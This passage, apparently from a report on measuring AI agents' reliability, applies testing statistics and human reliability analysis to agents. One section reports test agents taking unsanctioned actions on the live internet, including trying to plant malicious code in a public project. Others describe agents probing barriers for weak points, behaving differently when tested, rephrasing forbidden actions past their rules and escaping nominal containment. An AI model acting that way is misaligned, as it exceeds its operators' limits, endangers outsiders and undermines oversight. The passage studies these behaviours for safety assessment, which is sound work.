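Even for such steps, the budget may be better spent on one longer attempt. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares a vote among several short attempts with one agent that has the same total budget. In its invented example, a short attempt fails 16% of the time, and unlimited thinking reduces that only to 8%. A large vote then fails less often than the single agent if fewer than half of the short attempt's failures are shared, and more often if more than half are. A developer could measure the failure rates and the fraction of shared failures for a real step by running it repeatedly.

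A developer can also try to make the voters' errors less alike. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each vote so that one bad phrasing does not mislead every copy of the model. When the fault is in the evidence, giving each voter different evidence should help more, as a different drawing helped the checker in the pump job.

Voting is poorly suited to open planning. Five agents asked to design a large program may produce five different designs, all acceptable, with no majority. They may also all misread what the customer wants, and voting won't catch the mistake. Meyerson and colleagues avoided this problem in MAKER by supplying the plan themselves. In a preliminary experiment, they let the agents divide up multiplication problems and vote on the divisions, and the system reached 95% accuracy on pairs of six-digit numbers. But multiplication problems have known answers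 and well-known ways to split them up. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether important real problems can be divided into steps this simple.

A system can use disagreement in a vote as a signal to ask a person. In one of Patel and colleagues' cases, agents split 3–2 on how serious a security problem was, and the split prompted a human review. When the agents all share an error, they agree, so the vote does not prompt a review.

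This matters most for irreversible actions, such as sending a payment or deleting a database. Agents can vote on a payment before it is sent, but if they all misread the account number, the money will go to the wrong account and can't be recovered. For errors that matter even when they are rare, Samani and Atkeson recommend an independently verified mechanism that can stop the action. For example, a bank could use ordinary software to reject any payment to an account the customer has not approved, however many agents voted for it.

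## How low a failure rate testing can establish, and what it leaves out

A bank that lets AI agents send payments needs evidence that wrong payments are rare, and the best possible test result is a long run with none. If each payment goes wrong with probability p, the chance of n correct payments in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n payments without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n. The true rate could be higher, but then a run of n correct payments would have had less than a 5% chance of happening.

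The table assumes that each trial is an hour of work:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time with one agent | Time with 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 12.5 days | 3 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 342 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,420 years |

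The last row is aviation's target rate of catastrophic failures per flight hour. A single failure during the run raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 47,000 trials. If the developers fix the fault, the system has changed and they must start counting again.

Dividing a long job into steps does not reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the bank will accept at most one failure in 10,000 jobs, each with 100 similar steps. It can establish this by running 30,000 whole jobs without a failure, or by showing that a step fails less than once in a million tries, which keeps the failure rate for 100 steps below 1 in 10,000. The second method takes 3 million steps without a failure, the same number as in 30,000 jobs. If the 100 steps were all different, each would need its own 3 million tries.

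### Why testers cannot wait for very rare failures

Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, made this argument about flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

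Testing faster than real time helps when a system rarely receives input. If a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing covers more than a million years of operation. A flight control program handles ten inputs a second, so testing it at that speed takes as long as running it. Testing an agent on a task also takes about as long as the task itself, although its developers can run many more copies than an aircraft maker can.

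Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement would still take too long to be practical. Butler and Finelli tried this with records from six programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six stages of repair. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

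*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why testing and repair improve reliability more and more slowly. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later repairs remove faults that cause fewer failures. In tests of a military-style command and control program, the testing time needed to reach a given average time between failures was 22 times that average at the 40th failure and 70 times that average at the 130th.

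Combining several versions of a program does not avoid the limits of testing either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, testers could run them for 100 years and still have about a 92% chance of never seeing a joint failure. Anyone who took that result as proof of independence would overstate the system's reliability more than 300 times.

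### What earlier evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, which combines a starting belief (the prior) with the results of a test. They begin with an assessor who has no useful prior. After t₀ hours without a failure, this assessor should put the chance of another t clean hours at

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 99% chance of lasting another 10 hours and a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000. An assessor can give it even odds of lasting another billion hours only after watching it run for a billion hours without a failure.

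A prior can shorten the testing needed, but most of the resulting confidence then comes from the prior. In the simplest version of their formula, an assessor who already gives the system even odds of lasting b hours will give it even odds of lasting another b + t₀ hours after t₀ hours of testing without failure. To reach a million hours with a 1,000-hour test, the assessor must have given the system even odds of lasting 999,000 hours beforehand.

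Such a strong belief needs its own evidence, such as the record of the method used to build the system. If a method has met its target n times out of n, and the assessor had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the new product misses the target. Even this assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity for software. A developer would face the same difficulty in arguing that a new language model must be reliable because the last ten were.

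Mechanical engineers can also gain confidence by testing a part under more stress than it will meet in use, since a bridge that holds 40 tonnes will hold 20. Software has no comparable scale of stress, because a program can handle a complicated input and fail on a simple one. METR found that agents always succeed at some tasks and always fail at others of similar length, which suggests that the same is true of agents.

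British nuclear guidelines dealt with the problem by not letting companies assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand for their safety software, however well they had built and tested it. A plant that needed a lower probability had to add a separate safety system.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stand by their earlier argument but reject the fixed limits that others have drawn from it. How much reliability anyone can claim depends on the system and the evidence. Cheap computers now allow very large simulated tests, but then more of the doubt concerns the test itself, such as whether the program that marks the answers is correct.

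Suppose 300,000 clean trials put the failure rate below 1 in 100,000, but there is a 1% chance that the marking program misses a kind of failure that happens once in 100 trials. The expected failure rate is then about 1 in 9,000, and further trials would barely change it. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) study how to turn this kind of partial confidence into a cautious number. Under the most cautious method, an expert who is 99% sure that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 could claim only about 1 in 100, because the method assumes that the system always fails if the expert is wrong.

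*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), written at the British defence laboratory, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Ashmore warns that if standards never require a number, engineers will miss chances to reduce risk in cases where a number is available. This is compatible with the 1993 arguments, which concern extreme targets. An agent's owner who only needs to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 can do so with 3,000 suitable trials.

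### Applying this to language models

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends the Bayesian approach to language models with a method called HIP-LLM. It defines reliability as the chance that a model completes the next n tasks without a failure. If each task succeeds with probability θ, that chance is θ^n, which is the same formula as p^N but counts tasks instead of steps.

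The test tasks must come in the same proportions as in real use, a mix that software engineers call the operational profile. Suppose a model fails 1 in 1,000 coding tasks and 1 in 100 research tasks. It will fail 0.19% of the time for a user who gives it 90% coding tasks and 10% research tasks, but 0.55% of the time, nearly three times as often, for one who divides the work equally. A benchmark score depends on the mix of tasks its makers chose.

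HIP-LLM groups tasks into domains, such as coding and law, and divides them into subdomains, such as Python and C++. Results in one subdomain change the estimates for the others in its domain, which helps when a subdomain has little data. The method treats domains as independent, so failures in law don't affect the estimate for coding. A weakness that affects every domain, such as a tendency to misread long instructions, would violate this assumption.

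"Imprecise" in the name refers to the priors, or starting beliefs. The assessor chooses a range of priors instead of one and calculates the result for all of them. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 3 times in 10 tosses. A single moderate prior gives an estimate of 0.36 for the chance of heads. For their range of priors, they report estimates from 0.31 to 0.38, but their formula gives 0.29 to 0.43.

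A simplified example shows what such bounds mean for an agent that has completed 1,000 tasks without a failure. A sceptical assessor starts with no idea of the failure rate. An optimistic one expects 1 failure in 10,000 tasks, and is as confident in this as if they had already seen about 10,000 trials.

| Starting belief | Expected failure rate after the test | Chance that the next 1,000 tasks all succeed |
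|---|---|---|
| No idea | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| About 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 11,000 | 92% |

The gap between the rows measures how much the answer depends on the assessor's prior beliefs, and it narrows as data accumulate. But the true rate can lie above the range if every prior was too optimistic, so someone who needs an upper limit should use the sceptical row and check that its prior is sceptical enough.

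Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict the method to models that start each task with no memory of earlier ones. They say that agents whose tasks depend on one another through memory or tools need a fundamentally different statistical model. Nuclear engineers get around this problem with continuous sensor readings by counting a whole trajectory as a single trial. An owner who wipes an agent's memory after each job could do the same, but would need thousands of complete jobs. The method also assumes that the assessor can always tell success from failure.

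### Floors under combined human errors

Nuclear analysts face the same problem when they multiply human error probabilities. Suppose an accident happens only if three people each make a mistake, with probabilities of 0.003, 0.01 and 0.003. The product is 9 in 100 million, and nobody has observed enough accidents to support that number.

Many analysts therefore set a floor on the joint probability. In good-practice guidance from 2005, the NRC suggested about 1 in 100,000 unless the analyst could justify a lower value. It reasoned that analysts could hardly rule out every shared cause missing from their models, including unlikely ones such as an operator's heart attack. In the example, the floor raises the joint probability more than a hundredfold. Others in the industry have used lower floors, such as 1 in a million, for some kinds of accident.

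A floor can also distort the results. Once a sequence reaches it, better training or a fourth checker no longer lowers the calculated risk, so the plant gets no credit for a real improvement. If hundreds of unlikely sequences are all assigned the floor value, their sum can look like a serious danger that nobody has any evidence for. The floor's value is a judgement, much like the British cap on software.

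A system of voting agents needs a floor for the same reason. Its designer can estimate one by counting how often the voters share an error. If 10,000 trials produced no shared error, the designer could not claim a failure rate below 3 in 10,000 from that test, even if the product of the voters' separate error rates were lower.

### The conditions and failures that a limit covers

*Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) argued that no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim must specify which ones it covers. For an agent, 30,000 trials without a failure cover one version of the model, with one set of tools and instructions, on one mixture of tasks. Most agents in the Princeton study did worse when requests were reworded, so a limit on the failure rate measured with neatly written requests may not hold for hastily written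 ones.

A limit on the failure rate also covers only the failures that testers looked for. Most agent tests check whether the agent reached the goal, and an agent can reach it by doing something its owner would not have allowed. THERP has a related gap, because Swain and Guttmann counted a well-meaning operator's unwise shortcut as an error but left out sabotage.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered this problem in July 2026 while testing seven models on cybersecurity challenges. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of 122 runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

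AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards to measure what the models could do. Nobody had told the agents to stay away from outsiders, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But some agents acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

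According to AISI, the agents did these things to complete the task. That makes them closer to pilots who knowingly skip a procedure than to ordinary saboteurs or operators who turn the wrong valve by mistake. Unlike the agents' actions, though, those pilots' shortcuts rarely target strangers.

In October 2026 three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, named such events "control incidents" in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). In a control incident, agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits an operator has set on the task or on human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that if an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them, the agencies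 treat the action as instructed. The agencies' definition of near misses makes it possible to count events that a safeguard stopped in time.

### Whether such acts can have an error probability

In one sense, 10 runs in 122 already give a rate of about 8%. Airline observers counted deliberate violations in the same way. If the runs were independent, the true rate under AISI's conditions would probably be between 4% and 15%.

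But the rate varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10 runs, which is 21% of the 43 it took part in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other one, out of 35. The other five models had none in 44 runs combined, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 7%. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity, so the 10 runs provide less evidence than 10 independent events would.

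AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other conditions or outside tests. As in the Halden tests with false gauges, the testers created the context for the July runs, in this case a hard task, an open connection and few restrictions. The runs do not show how often ordinary users create the same context. Reports of incidents elsewhere cannot show how often the behaviour occurs if nobody recorded how many runs had no incident, and Pan and colleagues decline to calculate rates from such reports.

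A harder problem is that an agent pursuing a goal can search for a way around an obstacle. Suppose a test network has 1,000 possible exits and an engineer has left one open by mistake. An operator who accidentally tries one exit at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the open one, while an agent that tries them all will always find it. The chance of failure depends on how persistent and capable the agent is, so a rate measured on one model may be far too low for the next. Multiplying the failure rates of several barriers is also unsafe, because the same agent can look for the weak point in each.

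The agent may also behave differently when it is being tested. AISI had mixed evidence about when its agents understood that their actions were real, and could not settle the question. Tests will overestimate the failure rate in real use if agents misbehave because they think they are in an exercise, and underestimate it if agents behave well because they recognize a test. Running more trials of the same kind will not correct the error.

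A measured rate is still useful for comparing two models or two sets of instructions under the same conditions. For an upper limit, it is safer to assume that the agent will attempt the forbidden act and to rely on the barriers to stop it. Assuming a probability of 100% instead of 8% raises the estimate only about twelvefold. The US agencies similarly tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently.

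If 300 serious attempts to get past a barrier all fail, the barrier's failure rate could still be as high as about 1% for attempts of that kind. AISI reports that in several of its cases the margin was narrow and depended on a watchful person rather than a technical barrier. Removing a capability altogether, for example by disconnecting the test network from the internet, requires less knowledge of the agent's behaviour. But someone has to verify that the connection is gone. Pan and colleagues point out that agents in cyber evaluations have got past containment that existed only in name.

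## Attempts to apply human reliability analysis to AI agents

Several groups have carried parts of HRA over to AI systems, mostly its lists of errors and seldom its probabilities.

In the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA), which David Embrey published in 1986, an analyst divides a task into steps and goes through a fixed list of error types at each one, such as leaving out a check or picking the wrong item. In Human Reliability's *AI Agents and Human Performance*, the consultant Dominic Furniss extends SHERPA to work that people share with AI agents. In his example, an operator checks a reading and adjusts a valve, and a supervisor approves the change. Once an AI system does the monitoring and adjusting, the job grows from three steps to seven. People do four of the seven, one more than before, which adds an opportunity for human error. They review a recommendation,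 confirm or override it, watch the result and read the log.

Furniss also adds failures that are specific to AI. He had heard of a system that searched incident reports for patterns and returned hundreds of "glass-related" incidents only because the reports mentioned equipment with glass parts. The performance shaping factors he adds include how well people can follow what the system is doing and how often they have to step in. He gives no probabilities and reports no test, and his firm sells this kind of analysis.

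In *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) look for an agent equivalent of each item in the "dirty dozen", a list of twelve causes of human error. They match fatigue to a task that needs more context than the agent can process, stress to an environment that changes faster than the model can respond, and lack of resources to a missing tool.

Some of Bellay and colleagues' matches are loose. In their table, pressure means that an agent puts speed before accuracy. In their text, it means that an agent completes steps one and five of a five-step cyberattack and reports all five as done. Counting errors caused by pressure would require choosing one of these definitions. They also describe a weakness that the dozen does not cover, in which an agent may reject a forbidden action, then rephrase it until one version gets past its rules. If so, the chance of a violation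 grows with the length of the trajectory, and a single error probability for the task would not capture this. They published in a conference track for speculative ideas and report no error rates or experiments.

### AI in nuclear analyses and in teams of agents

Nuclear analysts have mostly asked how reliable a human operator is when an AI system helps. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, suggest several ways to account for the AI in existing methods. An analyst could count it under ergonomics in SPAR-H, as a source of complexity, or as something the operator needs training for. Counting it as a member of the team would require treating it more like a person than software, which they say "seems like science fiction at the moment". Nobody set the multipliers that adjust the error probability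 for any of these factors with AI in mind.

In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026), who works at the Norwegian institute that ran the Halden simulator tests, thinks that current methods can still handle the human part, because most modern ones start from the person's role rather than the technology. He is less optimistic about the AI part. AI engineers may be satisfied with 94% accuracy, but nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. One option he discusses is to confine the AI and base the safety claim on conventional systems. Neither paper estimates an error probability or tests a method.

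*Report 5*, an unsigned summary on a personal website, adds the useful idea from ATHEANA that a wrong recommendation from an AI system can be the context that makes a wrong action look right. The report's numbers are only illustrative because, as of April 2026, there were no data from evaluations of AI in nuclear work.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists six failure modes for systems in which several agents work together. They include "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs, and "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them. The report explains how organizations can look for these failures through simulations and staged tests, but it gives no general failure rates. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) borrows from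 human-factors investigations to trace an incident back through a chain of causes. Like other incident reports, this kind of analysis can explain a failure but gives no failure rate.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break a scenario into a sequence of events, ask experts for the probability of each and combine the answers by simulation, much as nuclear analysts do. They use the method to estimate harm, such as the yearly damage from cyberattacks that use AI, rather than how often an agent errs in ordinary work. They have applied it extensively to cyberattacks but say that such models are hard to validate because data on actual harm are scarce.

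Other researchers do the reverse and use language models to analyse human error. *KRAIL* (2024) uses them to estimate base HEPs with data from the IDHEAS family of methods. Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, asked Claude Opus 4.1 to write an IDHEAS-ECA analysis of a tube rupture. Two experts on the method found the scenario knowledge good but the analysis faulty, with required steps missing and terms mixed in from other methods. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, responds with a written specification that holds the model to one step at a time and makes it report missing evidence, though he only illustrates it. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *TEAM-SimHRA*, had language models play the crews at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The simulations passed 43.5%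 and 52.6% of their plausibility checks, respectively. The simulated Three Mile Island crew took 134.8 minutes to correct its diagnosis, compared with 138 in reality. However, a hidden moderator steered the agents whenever their recovery was historically implausible, so the close match is weak evidence that such agents can predict what a real crew would do.

### The nearest thing to a test

Searches of the research literature and the web found no full HRA of an AI agent that had been checked against the agent's measured failure rate, though one may exist, since the searches were not exhaustive. The closest work found was *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026). It combines separate failure rates into a prediction for a whole system, but omits performance shaping factors, recovery and any breakdown into steps.

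The system reads a web page about a chemical and lists the chemical's official hazard statements. Three models each read saved pages for nine substances, ten times per substance. GPT-5-mini never failed. On the seven substances with more than one hazard statement, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 69 runs, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open-weight model, failed in 30 of 70. A majority vote then kept each statement that at least two models had reported.

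Tunctürk and colleagues assumed that the models erred independently and that the voting step failed once in 1,000 times. They calculated from the models' separate failure rates that the vote should fail 3.6% to 6.2% of the time. The same statistical method applied to the vote's actual results gave 1.2% to 5.0%. The two ranges overlap, but the researchers call this a consistency check, not a prediction, because both ranges come from the same runs.

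The overlap was also partly luck. Gemini's failures all came from one substance and Qwen's from three others. If Gemini had instead failed on one of Qwen's three, the vote would have failed about seven more times in 90 runs. The vote's one actual failure happened when a server error wiped out Gemini's answer and one of the two remaining models omitted a hazard statement. The calculation had no branch for a lost answer. An HRA event tree has the same weakness, since it covers only the failures that the analyst thought of.

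### An illustrative analysis of an agent

The numbers in this example are invented except where stated. An agent must get 60 steps right and has a 1% chance of error at each. It repairs 52% of its errors, so an unrepaired error remains at 0.48% of steps. A separate check at the end misses 20% of bad results if it is independent of the agent, and (1 + 0.2)/2, or 60%, at THERP's high level of dependence. Results that the check rejects do not count as failures, because somebody can redo the work.

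| What the analysis includes | Calculation | Chance of a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors only | 1 − 0.99^60 | 45% |
| Errors and repairs | 1 − 0.9952^60 | 25% |
| Errors, repairs and an independent check | 25% × 0.2 | 5% |
| Errors, repairs and a highly dependent check | 25% × 0.6 | 15% |

Only the 52% figure comes directly from measurements of agents, in ReInBench. The analysis assumes that a run succeeds exactly when the agent repairs every error, which was often untrue in that dataset.

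An analyst could count the 60 steps in past trajectories, after deciding which of them were necessary. Researchers have measured the error rate per step, but their results vary too much to give one value. GPT-4.1 mini erred on about 1 in 1,000 moves in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, while Rahman and colleagues found that a software repair step that followed a correct step was wrong 3.0% of the time. Nobody has measured the 20% failure rate for this kind of check. GPT-4 missed 84% of the invalid plans when it checked its own work, though it is an old model. Some support for the high dependence comes from panels of AI judges, whose errors were correlated about that strongly, but that correlation was between judges, and here the dependence is between a worker and a checker.

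| Error rate per step | After repairs | With an independent check | With a highly dependent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (puzzle moves) | 2.8% | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| 1% (invented) | 25% | 5% | 15% |
| 3% (software repairs) | 58% | 12% | 35% |

The estimate ranges from 0.6% to 35%, a factor of about 60, even with the assumed repair rate and accuracy of the check held fixed. Nuclear analysts' estimates for a single action at Halden differed by about as much.

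Checking such an analysis would take fairly little work. If an agent did 100 complete jobs of this kind and somebody established the true result of each, about 5 bad results would get past an independent check and about 15 would get past a highly dependent one. That difference is large enough to show which assumption was closer. The analyst would have to measure the inputs on different jobs and write down the prediction before the test, a step the hazard-statement study omitted.

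### Whether HRA's assumptions hold for agents

THERP depends on task types that stay the same. Choosing a labelled valve is much the same job each time, and the procedure fixes the order of the steps. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared the tools that different models used when they succeeded at the same task. On 58% of the tasks in a large benchmark, successful runs shared most of their tools, with an average overlap above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was lower on the other 42%, so an analyst would struggle to list the steps for those tasks in advance.

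*Capable but Unreliable* also found 515 combinations of a model and a task in which the model succeeded on some runs and failed on others. Error probabilities in HRA are meant to describe that kind of variation, but a single probability for a type of task can mislead when the tasks within it have very different probabilities. Qwen's 30 failures came from failing all ten runs on each of three substances, and it never failed on the other four. Its failure rate was 43% across all the pages, but either 0% or 100% on each page. The researchers had set Qwen's temperature to zero, which makes repeated runs more alike, but METR also found many tasks on which an agent always succeeded or always failed.

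HRA also assumes that error rates carry over between settings, as Bell and Swain did when they borrowed numbers from other industries. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a language model has a failure rate only for a particular mix of tasks. In the test on chemical pages, a small change in the task was enough to change the error rate. With the same prompt and kind of page, Qwen made no mistakes in 20 runs on substances with a single hazard statement.

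The setting can also change during a run. Wang and colleagues cite figures showing that, with GPT-4, the coding agent SWE-agent eventually succeeded in 90.5% of its attempts at an edit, but in only 57.2% after an edit had failed. If the ordinary failure rate is taken as 9.5%, THERP's dependence formula needs a weight of about 0.37, between moderate and high dependence, to give the 42.8% failure rate after a failed edit. Part of the gap between the two failure rates must come from difficult edits, which are more likely to fail both times.

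Rabanser and colleagues changed only one working condition at a time, so whether the effects of conditions multiply for agents is an open question. If GPT-5.2's GAIA ratios for tool faults (0.62) and rewording (0.73) multiply, its success rate would fall from 33% to 15% under both conditions together. If the increases in its failure rate multiply instead, as in HEART, its success rate would fall to 10%. Running the 165 questions five times each with both changes (825 runs) would probably show which rule is closer for that model.

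### Many copies of one operator

A human error probability describes a varied population of people, but a company that uses an AI agent often runs many copies of one model. Suppose 3 of a firm's 100 clerks misread a new form, so about 3% of forms go wrong every day. If the firm replaces the clerks with 100 copies of a model that has a 3% chance of misreading the form, and every copy reads it the same way every time, the expected error rate is still 3%. But there is now a 97% chance that no forms are wrong and a 3% chance that they all are, so the average is of little use to an owner who wants an upper limit on how many forms go wrong in a day.

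Patel and colleagues justify treating repeated calls to a model as independent by giving each call a different random seed and temperature setting. These settings change how the model picks among likely words but not what it learned in training, so they can't remove a misunderstanding that all the copies share. Copies do have one advantage over clerks, which is that once somebody finds the misunderstanding and corrects the instructions, the correction reaches every copy at once.

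Models also change much faster than people. Pilots' rate of read-back errors was nearly the same after 24 years, so the old figure was still valid. In the four months between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the success rate on GAIA nearly doubled and the large loss from faulty tools disappeared. Skogstad and colleagues warn that an analysis of an AI system that keeps learning will quickly go out of date. Replacing one model with another has the same effect, and users may not notice the replacement. Tunctürk and colleagues accessed two of their three models by general names rather than dated versions, so the same test could later run on a different model. A table of nominal error probabilities for agents would need a model version and an expiry date for every entry.

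### What agents make easier

Agents are easier to test than people, so analysts could collect the kind of error data that Swain never got. Meyerson and colleagues estimated their models' error rates by testing them on a random sample of moves from the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. They could do this because a fixed strategy determined the correct starting position and move for every step. The error rates stayed stable as they added disks, so measurements on a small puzzle predicted the error rates on a larger one reasonably well. Bell and Swain had to assume that error rates would transfer between settings in this way.

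Testing agents costs little compared with running reactor simulators. About 3,300 attempts, enough to see ten errors at a rate of 3 in 1,000, would cost a few dollars at the million-move run's price per call. Testers can also repeat a step under several conditions at once, or restart an agent just after an error to see whether it makes another. This lets them measure multipliers and dependence, which nuclear analysts mostly have to estimate by judgment.

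Cheap testing also makes frequent replacement, which worries Skogstad and colleagues, less of a problem. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest rerunning the whole assessment whenever the model, the prompt or the mix of uses changes, and making a good result a condition of release. Frequent replacement then means paying for repeated assessments.

Most jobs lack the puzzle's answer key, however, so someone has to judge whether an agent's choice of search term or program design was an error. Testers can avoid this by looking at complete runs. Wang and colleagues give the formula

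P(no failure in N steps) = (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λ_N),

where λ_t is the hazard rate at step t. Unlike p^N, this holds however strongly the steps depend on one another. But measuring the hazard rate at late steps requires many complete runs, and anyone who has those can simply count how many failed.

Dividing a job into steps is most useful when complete runs are too slow, expensive or dangerous to repeat thousands of times. It also helps an owner find which step to fix. For example, a developer can't repeat a job that moves real money 3,000 times as a test, but can test the step that copies the account number on old invoices.
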